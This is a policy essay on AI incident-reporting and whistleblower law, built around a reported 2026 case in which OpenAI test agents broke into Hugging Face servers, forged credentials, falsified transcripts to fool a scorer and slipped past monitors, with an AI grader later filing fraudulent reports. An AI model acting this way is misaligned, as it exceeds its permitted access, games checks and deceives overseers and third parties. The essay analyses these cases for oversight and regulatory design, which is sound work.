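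SB 53 was in force throughout, but the break-in is hard to fit under any of its four kinds of critical safety incident. The loss-of-control clause comes closest, but like the one on model weights, it requires death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. A break-in that causes neither is not reportable under these two clauses, regardless of how many servers the agents control.

OpenAI would probably win a dispute over whether the incidents fall under the clause on catastrophic risk. The clause has no separate injury condition, and an autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, so a lawyer for the state could argue that this route materialised and that any resulting harm is enough. But the definition concerns mass casualties or enormous damage, and it seems a stretch to say that such a risk materialised when agents copied some code and data.

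The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer, and it has three conditions. One is that the agents used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls or monitoring. They falsified transcripts, but METR found they were trying to fool the test's scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer counts as monitoring. The forged credentials that agents used against OpenAI's server are a better example, if deceiving a computer counts as deceiving the company that owns it.

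The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, whereas OpenAI's test asked agents to break into assigned practice targets. OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that it got the behaviour it was testing for, because it had switched off safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. The exception doesn't help OpenAI with the notes and internet access of May, which arose in ordinary training tasks, though those involved less deception.

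Finally, the conduct must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible, which is close to an admission. But the damage was limited, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A cautious company would have reported under this clause, but one that didn't want to report could have found a reason not to in each condition.

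### Do European duties cover a model in testing?

The EU's rules do not require an injury before an incident must be reported. If the Code's five-day period for serious cybersecurity breaches began on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. However, the duty may not have applied, because the AI Act exempts models still in research or development. An internal prototype carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI can reasonably argue that the exemption covers it.

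GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to exclude because the exclusion is for models that have not yet reached the market, and OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 commercially. Agents running Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI can reply that these agents ran without the commercial version's safeguards, but removing a marketed model's safeguards for a test does not obviously make it a new model.

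Lawyers disagree about whether the research exemption applies. TNW, relaying Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption put such testing beyond the law's reach. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission evidently does not regard the exemption as a complete bar. It could impose fines only from 2 August, after the break-in, so its case may be stronger on what the companies did or failed to report afterwards.

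### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's central figures: OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had disclosed 27 to the public. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

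The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. SB 53's maximum fine is far higher, so the state's choice of statutes is some evidence that SB 53's incident clauses fit the facts badly. The evidence is weak because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws, and because the state wants court orders as well as money.

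OpenAI replied that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (CNBC, quoted in Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It points to its technical report, the outside investigation and its disclosure framework, and objects that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But it does not explain why more than 50 of the incidents were still not public.

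### Which changes to the law would have helped

Removing the injury condition from California's clause on loss of control would have helped most with the early warnings, but only together with a rule on whose knowledge starts the 15-day reporting deadline. If the deadline had run from what the team saw in late May, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. If it had run from the security incident of 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline from 5 July would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

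Even then, OpenAI could have denied that a few agents on the internet amounted to a loss of control. A fixed list of reportable events that included unauthorised internet access by an agent would leave less to argue about, and would also have covered the German wiki site. An early report still might not have prevented the break-in, because California's emergency office cannot demand further documents or stop a test.

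Extending the EU duty to unreleased models would have had a similar effect. A report on the server takeover would have been due by 10 July if the AI Office considered it a serious breach. Neither change would have made the Hugging Face break-in public sooner, since Hugging Face published three days after the attack ended and OpenAI admitted its part well before the European or Californian deadline. Deleting the evaluation exception from California's deception clause would also have made little difference, because OpenAI would still have had to decide that catastrophe had become materially more likely.

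The June incidents that OpenAI discovered in August and September show the need for a duty to monitor agents during training and testing, and to keep the logs. Shorter deadlines and larger fines would not have helped directly. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the incidents, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation traffic. When an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on 6 October, OpenAI reported the incident on its disclosure page within ten days. This is only one case, but a monitoring duty should produce this kind of improvement.

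The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. With a log, an official could easily find the gap between 80 incidents and 27. SB 53's confidentiality rules would still keep the public from seeing it, so the law would also have to require companies to publish a regular count, with a line or two on each incident. OpenAI may not object to a stronger law in principle. According to Goryachev, who blogs on the subject, the company cited its July disclosure when it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

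## Giving named staff and auditors a direct line to the authorities

California, New York, Illinois and the EU require the company to report, so its managers and lawyers decide whether an event qualifies. A stronger law requires a particular person, such as an auditor or a named safety officer, to report even if the chief executive disagrees. A softer version allows that person to report but doesn't require it. Financial auditors, drug companies and aircraft makers have worked under such rules.

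### Section 10A: one day for the company, one for the auditor

Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It governs accounting firms that audit companies with publicly traded securities. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1* contains the procedure:

1. The auditor comes across information suggesting that the company has broken the law. It works out whether this is likely and how it would affect the accounts. It then tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
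2. If management and the board do not put things right, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board. This step applies only if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts and the failure to fix it would justify an unfavourable audit report or the auditor's resignation.
3. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
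4. If no copy arrives in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may resign, but it has to send the report anyway.

Suppose the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday. The company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If the auditor has no copy of the notice by the end of Tuesday, it must write to the SEC by Wednesday, and it does not have to find out whether the company notified the SEC. A company that expects its auditor to do this has little to gain by staying silent.

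The law bars private lawsuits against an audit firm over the findings in a required report. The SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to report, along with anyone else who caused the failure.

Companies and auditors rarely reach the last two steps. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission "Rule 10A-1"* (2025) gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years, roughly 145 in total, and attributes the low number to the high threshold. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, followed up the first 29 reports. The SEC had taken action against eight of the companies and was still investigating ten. It had closed the other eleven cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem or gone out of business. These are good results for a reporting system, since most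 of the reports had led to action or a continuing investigation.

The SEC had also brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report, or one alleged failure for every four reports, counting only the failures the SEC found. An earlier review, GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, records a disagreement about why reports were so rare. The accountants' professional institute thought boards usually dealt with a problem once the auditor raised it. SEC staff accepted this as one reason but thought auditors might also be deciding that no report was required. Both explanations are plausible, and the disagreement can't be resolved from the number of reports. If the institute is right, the rule works mainly as a threat, and a low number of reports is a sign that it is working.

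An AI law could copy the sequence of steps but would need a different trigger. The company broke no law when its monitor missed 12 of 50 forbidden actions, and it could always promise to fix the monitor before the auditor reached the second step.

### British auditors and the word "may"

British rules set a much lower threshold for auditors of banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), auditors breach no duty to a client if they tell a regulator something in good faith and reasonably believe it is relevant to the regulator's work. The act also lets the Treasury specify circumstances in which auditors must report such information.

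The Treasury's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* (2001) originally required auditors to report to the regulator if they reasonably believed that a firm may have broken a relevant rule and that the breach may be of material significance to the regulator. Auditors did not have to show that a breach was likely, or wait for the board to fail to act. The act now requires auditors of banks and investment firms to inform the firm's management body at the same time as the regulator, unless there are compelling reasons not to. According to *Auditors obligations to report to the FCA*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the duty to report continues after an auditor's appointment ends, so a firm cannot end it by changing auditors.

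A low reporting threshold helps only if auditors are willing to report. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the accounting firm PwC £15 million, its first fine against an audit firm. During its 2016 audit of London Capital & Finance, which sold bonds to the public, PwC came to suspect that the company might be involved in fraud. PwC later concluded that the accounts were accurate and never told the regulator about its suspicions. The FCA (2024) held that PwC had to report the suspicions whether or not it still had them. London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019, and the government and the industry's compensation scheme have since paid investors about £173 million. An earlier report might have reduced the losses if the regulator had acted on it.

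The rule that a suspicion must be reported even after it is resolved would matter at an AI developer. A safety team that sees an agent evade its monitor will often find an innocent explanation within a week, and if finding one cancelled the duty to report, the company would have a strong incentive to do so.

### The drug-safety officer

Every company that holds a licence to sell a medicine in the EU must have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", the monitoring of a medicine's harmful effects. The consultation draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* describes the role in detail. The officer must be an individual who lives and works in the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Regulators have the officer's name and can reach them or a deputy at any hour.

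The officer's most useful power is access to information. The company should make sure relevant information reaches the officer without a request, and let them see anything else they consider relevant. This includes information about unfinished clinical trials and, at any time of day, data from the company's side-effects database. The officer should also be able to trigger an audit. The officer is also responsible for giving regulators any other information that bears on a medicine's benefits and risks, even if nobody has asked for it.

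Unlike an outside auditor, the officer runs the safety system and learns of problems as they arise. Running the system gives the officer real authority over it, but they may have to report failures that are partly their own. The company chooses and pays the officer and can replace them. It should notify the agency within 10 calendar days of a change, according to EMA's *New Organisation First User EU QPPV/RP or Change of EU QPPV/RP*, but that does little to help an officer who has already been forced out.

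### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft before anyone can sell them. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of this work to manufacturers, which have far more staff than the FAA and whose engineers know the products. Under a programme created in 2005, Boeing employees known as authorized representatives checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf.

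Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different place, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down and could act on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

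*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an internal Boeing meeting in June 2013. Participants discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. An authorized representative agreed with the plan. CBS News reported that simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone.

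Boeing later asked the FAA at least twice to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals, arguing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The committee leaders DeFazio and Larsen pointed out in a letter to colleagues that MCAS activated during normal flight in both crashes. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA or airlines, and no rule required it to.

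In 2016 an authorized representative, who had an official role with the FAA, raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and the effect of faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA. Both problems were central to the two 737 MAX crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which representatives failed to pass important safety information to the FAA because they had no duty to do so.

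In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the representatives also reported "undue pressure". DeFazio and Larsen add that 29% of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had already tried to protect the programme's independence through a settlement that took effect in January 2016. It barred the two most senior people in Boeing's programme from advocating for the company, and Boeing paid $12 million. The FAA certified the plane 14 months after the settlement took effect.

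A call to the FAA might not have been enough. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing. In a 2020 survey, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. Still, an FAA engineer who knew about both the single sensor and the 10-second test would have had good grounds to demand a redesign.

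### The 2020 reform and what reviewers found

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. This would have covered MCAS. The FAA individually approves the employees who act on its behalf and assigns advisers to them. The act makes it illegal for other employees to interfere with their work, and neither the manufacturer nor the FAA may stop them from communicating directly with the agency.

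The communication rule gives representatives the right to call the FAA but doesn't require them to, so a representative with a worry like the one from 2016 could still decide that an internal memo is enough. The disclosure duty fills part of this gap, but it applies to the company rather than the representative.

Early evidence on the representatives' independence was discouraging. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's representatives, and about a third described pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. The sample was small and the reform was only months old. In February 2024 an expert panel set up by the act published a fuller review. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. It also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that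 decide whom the company lays off first.

The reform therefore seems to have helped without solving the problem. Nobody has shown whether representatives now tell the FAA things they would previously have kept inside Boeing, which is the most important result for anyone copying the reform. The door panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024 is poor evidence either way, because the cause was bolts left out at the factory, not a concealed design flaw.

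### A safety officer for an AI developer

An AI version could start with a law that requires each large frontier developer to give the authority the names of a safety officer and a deputy. Stelling and colleagues found that, besides Anthropic, only three of twelve companies (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mention even a related role in their policies, and none of the three describes it in detail.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps approve the company's risk reports, and someone who has approved a report will find it awkward to tell the government that it is misleading. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works. The safety officer would fit better in that team, with no power to approve launches and no responsibility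 for the monitors. They would have less influence over daily work than a drug-safety officer has, but fewer mistakes of their own to hide.

The officer would need access to test results, agent logs, security alerts, draft risk reports and the safety committee's papers. They should receive much of this automatically. An officer at OpenAI who received a copy of every security alert could have learned of the agents' message board without depending on someone to tell them. The officer should also be able to question staff and order a test to be rerun.

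The duty to report could cover four kinds of matter:

- any event on a fixed list, such as an agent evading its monitor outside testing;
- any test result that the officer reasonably believes may matter to the authority, even if the company has since explained it;
- a statement to the authority or the public that the officer reasonably believes to be misleading, including one that misleads by omission;
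- a refusal to give the officer information, or an attempt to influence what they report.

For everything else, the officer would have a right to report in good faith, as British auditors do. The company would receive a copy at the same time, unless there was a compelling reason to withhold it, so that it could correct mistakes but not block the report. Deadlines could follow Section 10A, with the company getting one business day to report an event itself and send the officer a copy. If it did not do both, the officer would report the event on the next business day.

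In the monitor example, the officer sees the result in the test database on the day the researcher records it, and asks whether the test was sound. If it was, the officer sends the result to the authority as "12 misses in 50 runs", with the model version and the researcher's notes. If the company later reports that the monitor "caught most attempts", the authority can compare that claim with the count it already has.

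Only the board should be able to dismiss the officer, and only for causes listed in the law, after giving the authority written reasons at least 30 days in advance. The authority could then interview the officer while the officer still had access to the files. The expert panel's findings about Boeing suggest that protection from dismissal alone is not enough, so the board should also set the officer's pay and exclude the position from ordinary layoffs. Shares in the company would be a poor form of pay, since a report could reduce their value. The duty to report should continue after the officer leaves, as it does for British auditors.

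Lawmakers could place a similar duty on outside auditors, provided the auditors' contracts gave them enough access to find problems. In Illinois, an amendment modelled on the British regulations could require a developer's annual auditor to tell the Attorney General about a suspected breach without waiting for the audit to end.

### Concealment, over-reporting and capture

An engineer who knows that the safety officer must pass things on may stop talking to them. At Boeing, the representative's 2016 concerns at least came up inside the company, and a duty to report might have made colleagues more guarded. The loss could outweigh the gain, as an invented example shows. Suppose an officer without a duty to report hears of 80% of serious problems, gets half of those fixed internally and reports 10% of the rest. The share of problems that somebody either fixes or reports is

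0.80 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.44.

Suppose the duty makes the officer report 90% of the problems that the company does not fix. If colleagues remained as open as before, the share would rise to 76%. If the officer heard of only 40% of problems, the share would fall to 38%, which is worse than having no duty. The duty breaks even when the officer hears of about 46% of problems, so in this example it is worthwhile unless it cuts off more than about two-fifths of what the officer used to hear.

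Automatic access to logs and test results sets a minimum for that figure, so access matters as much as the duty itself. Attempts at concealment can also alert auditors. London Capital & Finance gave PwC misleading information, and a senior person there behaved aggressively towards the auditors. This behaviour helped make PwC suspicious. But logs don't help with a test that nobody ran, or with a conversation that people deliberately left unrecorded.

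Personal liability could cause the opposite problem, in which officers report everything to protect themselves. An officer who thinks only of their own interests will report a matter when

q × F > c,

where q is the chance that the authority later decides the matter was reportable, F is the fine for staying silent, and c is what reporting costs the officer. If reporting costs $5,000 in time and goodwill, a fine of $200,000 leads the officer to report anything with more than a 2.5% chance of being reportable. A fine of $20,000 raises that threshold to 25%. American banks and other financial firms face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, and they file several million reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up closely.

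Over-reporting would be easier to manage in AI because there are few frontier developers. Ten officers who each sent a report every working day would produce about 2,500 a year, which a small technical staff could sort through. The record of Section 10A, with its high threshold and its penalties only for wilful failures, suggests that silence is at least as great a danger. Under the same formula, fines alone cannot prevent silence. If reporting would cost an officer $1 million in lost pay and shares, a $200,000 fine will not persuade them to report even when q is 100%. A legislature that wants honest reports therefore has to reduce what officers lose by reporting (c) before it raises the fine (F).

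Capture is harder to fix. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture an internal audit team, and that the team's value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practice. An officer may have spent ten years at a company, share its beliefs about which risks are serious and hope to become an executive there. Such an officer may never receive an improper instruction, because they will already agree with management that most findings are not worth reporting.

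The section of the U.S. Code that contains Section 10A has several defences against this. The partner who leads an audit must step aside after five years. An audit firm may not sell services such as bookkeeping or management advice to a company it audits. If someone who worked on a company's audit at the firm becomes that company's chief executive or finance chief, the firm must wait a year before auditing it again. An AI law could likewise limit the safety officer to a single five-year term and bar them from an executive post at the company for a year or two afterwards. Qualified people would be hard to find, since most of those who understand frontier models well enough already work for the developers or own shares in them.

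The authority could also check the officer's judgement by drawing a random sample each quarter from the test results and alerts that the officer decided not to report. If the sample contained a finding like the 12 misses in 50, the authority could ask why. A captured officer would then face some risk of exposure even if every colleague stayed silent. The FAA's record suggests that this would work only if the people reading the sample could act on it without their own managers overruling them to please the company.

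## Protecting employees who disclose

Most people who see safety evidence at an AI developer are engineers, testers, security staff and contractors, not auditors or safety officers. The laws described so far do not require them personally to report anything. Whistleblower laws protect those who choose to report, and give them a claim against an employer that retaliates.

No American whistleblower law covers every private employer and every subject. Federal protections apply to particular fields, such as railways, food and securities, and Congress has not yet passed one for AI. Staff in California rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies to all industries, and section 1107.1, which SB 53 added for frontier developers (both reproduced by FindLaw). New York removed the whistleblower clause from its RAISE Act before passing it. The sponsor, Alex Bores, said existing labour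 law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). That law is section 740 of the state's Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate).

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The main U.S. proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties.

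| | California § 1102.5 | SB 53's addition (§ 1107.1) | New York § 740 | EU Directive and AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
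| What they may disclose | Breaches of law | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a danger; security flaws |
| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe | Reasonable belief |
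| Whom they may tell | Government agencies; managers | Attorney General; federal authorities; managers | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after a supervisor | Company channels; authorities; the public in limited cases | Regulators, Attorney General, Congress; managers |
| Proof of retaliation | Report contributed; employer then needs clear and convincing evidence | Same | Employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds | Employer must justify its action | Same as California |
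| Remedies | Job back, lost pay, up to $10,000, legal fees | Court orders, legal fees | Job back, lost pay, up to $10,000, punitive damages | Vary by country | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

### Lawbreaking or danger

Section 1102.5 protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a law or regulation. This test is fairly clear, because an employee can show a lawyer the facts and the statute, and an employer can see in advance which reports it has to tolerate.

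However, much of what worries safety staff at AI companies breaks no law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the research group LawAI, gives an example. Suppose internal tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. Unless the release breaks some law, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who warns the government.

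New York's law would protect the tester because it covers reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. The earlier wording, reproduced in the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, covered only actual violations that also endangered the public. An employee who honestly misread a regulation had no claim, even if the danger was real.

The monitor's 12 misses in 50 runs break no law by themselves. If the company planned to run the agent on its own servers with that monitor, an engineer in New York could argue that the practice posed a substantial and specific danger. An engineer in California who relied on section 1102.5 would have to find a breach. SB 53 makes that easier by creating new duties. If the company published a materially misleading account of how well the monitor worked, or skipped a test that its own safety framework required, any employee could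 report that to the state. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this increase in reportable matters the act's major success for whistleblowers.

Gaps in a company's duty to report also leave gaps in its employees' protection. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, so an employee who told California about it could not easily have claimed to be reporting a breach of SB 53. The employee would have had to rely on something else, such as computer-crime law.

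The EU's rules protect only reports of lawbreaking, but the lack of protection for reports of danger matters less there than elsewhere. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger will often be breaking the law too. The exception is a model still in testing, if the Act's research exemption applies to it.

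### What SB 53's limits exclude

SB 53 also protects California employees who report dangers, within narrow limits. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The limits are the same as for incident reports, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) shows: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind.

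Suppose an engineer believes that a flaw could lead an agent to shut down a hospital's systems, and that one such attack could kill or seriously injure 40 people. This falls below the threshold of more than 50 people in a single incident. Ten separate attacks of this size would also fall below it, even though they could kill or seriously injure 400 people in total. LawAI notes that New York's law has no such threshold and covers significant harm to even one person.

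The list of incidents excludes other dangers, however large. When SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI pointed out that it would not cover a model that gave terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives. The final act doesn't either, because its weapons clause leaves out conventional weapons. The clause on attacks without meaningful human oversight also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs.

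SB 53 protects employees who disclose a danger before it causes harm, and it requires them to have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. Some critics describe the act as narrower than this. A December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newspaper, listed it as giving no protection before harm occurs. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The better criticism is that engineers can rarely estimate casualties well enough to know whether a danger is above the act's limit. They have to decide whether to speak before any court has judged whether their estimate was reasonable.

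The danger ground is also limited to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. OpenAI discovered its agents' takeover of the software server only after a crash. The first person to notice such a crash may be an engineer who maintains servers and has no safety role, and the court's reading could affect whether that engineer is covered.

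Neither California section, 1102.5 or 1107.1, protects contractors, although LawAI notes that AI companies often use them to attack and evaluate models. A contractor who works full-time for a single company on a long contract could try to persuade a court that they are an employee. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because a family member, such as a spouse, made a report. Section 1107.1 has no such rule, which matters because many couples in the San Francisco area both work in AI.

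### The federal bill and "failure to appropriately respond"

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no casualty threshold and covers all current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects those who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security flaw that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

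In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to remove the words about failing to respond, so that the danger alone would be enough. They wrote the paper for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Both otherwise support the bill.

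Their first objection is that the employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. They add that the bill does not define an appropriate response and that no other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase, so courts would need years to settle its meaning. Meanwhile, an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the employee had no protection.

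The first objection seems overstated. The bill protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so the employee would need a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. But it may still be unclear which beliefs are reasonable. Suppose the company adds a second monitor that catches 6 of the 12 attempts the first one missed, so 6 of 50 attempts still succeed. A safety researcher and a manager may disagree about whether that is adequate, and neither can know which view a judge would consider reasonable.

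The clause also creates a timing problem that Gitau and colleagues do not mention. The bill uses the same definition for internal reports. When an employee first tells a supervisor about a danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond badly. Read literally, the clause leaves this first warning unprotected unless it also concerns a breach of law or a security flaw. The drafters may have wanted to give companies the first chance to fix a problem, but the clause works against that aim by making the first internal warning the riskiest one. Deleting the words would be better than defining them.

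Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. As drafted, it would give no federal protection to a researcher who reported that a company had broken SB 53. They would also protect employees who help a colleague make a report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful. California and New York already protect some such refusals.

### How sure, and whom to tell

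These laws all use roughly the same standard of belief. The employee may be wrong, as long as someone with the same information could reasonably have reached the same conclusion. Illinois's general whistleblower law has a standard that is easier to meet, which LawAI quotes as a "good faith belief". An engineer who honestly but carelessly misreads a log might be protected in Illinois but not in California.

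Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel that large developers must provide, but needs reasonable cause for protection against retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. California's SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Its list of recipients does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. The office would count as a government agency under section 1102.5, but only for reports of lawbreaking. An employee who sent a warning to the most obvious office could therefore lose SB 53's protection for reporting dangers.

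New York allows employees to disclose to many public bodies, including Congress, courts, regulators and the police, but they must first make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and allow a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would conceal evidence or already knows and will not act. The federal bill allows employees to go straight to a regulator or a member of Congress.

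Neither the American laws nor the bill expressly protects disclosure to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting it, except for classified information, when official reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU directive already protects public disclosure in some circumstances.

Staff outside Europe may get little from the directive. AIWI explains that anyone who learned of a breach through their work can use the EU AI Office's reporting channel. But protection against dismissal comes from the national laws that carry out the directive, and some countries may be late in applying those laws to AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an explanatory site on the Act. An engineer in San Francisco who reported a breach of the AI Act probably could not use them against a Californian employer. Section 1102.5 would not protect the engineer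 either, because it covers only breaches of local, state and federal rules. For most staff of American developers, the EU channel therefore mainly offers confidentiality.

### The employers' case for narrow protection

Companies have a legitimate reason to fear a broad whistleblower law, because many of their employees know things that would be very valuable to a competitor. LawAI argues that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights or algorithms by hiring someone who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

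Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify for protection, more of them will use it unfairly against their employers. AI companies had also told the bill's drafters that they worried about bad publicity. Earlier drafts covered contractors, board members and company officers, but amendments in early September 2025 removed them. The senator's office told the Public Press that the late changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

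Another advantage of the "covered employee" limit, according to LawAI, is better-informed reports, because safety staff are better placed than a salesperson to judge whether a test result is alarming. A manager may also hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who has recently raised a concern, and a broad law gives more employees that protection.

These arguments support limiting where information may go more than limiting who may report it. SB 53 already allows disclosure only to officials and certain people inside the company, so adding contractors would not permit anyone to send model weights to a competitor or a newspaper. The safety staff the act covers also hold some of the most sensitive information, so excluding others does little for secrecy. As a compromise, LawAI suggests protecting any good-faith report of a substantial and specific danger, but only if it goes to a government office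 that can handle secrets securely.

The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways and found that the federal laws gave wider protection. All of them protected contractors and covered safety hazards that broke no law. An AI company could argue that baseless warnings are harder to recognise in AI because its hazards are less well understood. That calls for competent staff at the office receiving the warnings, but it is a weak reason to let an employer dismiss a contractor for writing to that office.

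### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report, so much depends on who has to prove what. California uses a two-step test, which the state's Supreme Court confirmed for section 1102.5 in 2022. According to AALRR's *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*, the employee must first show that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, meaning a high probability, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 and the federal bill use the same test.

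Suppose a court thinks it 70% likely that a report contributed to a dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee passes the first step. The company would win at the second if it only had to show that its account was more likely than not, but California requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which means a high probability. Courts do not give that standard an exact percentage, but 60% is hardly a high probability, so the employee should win.

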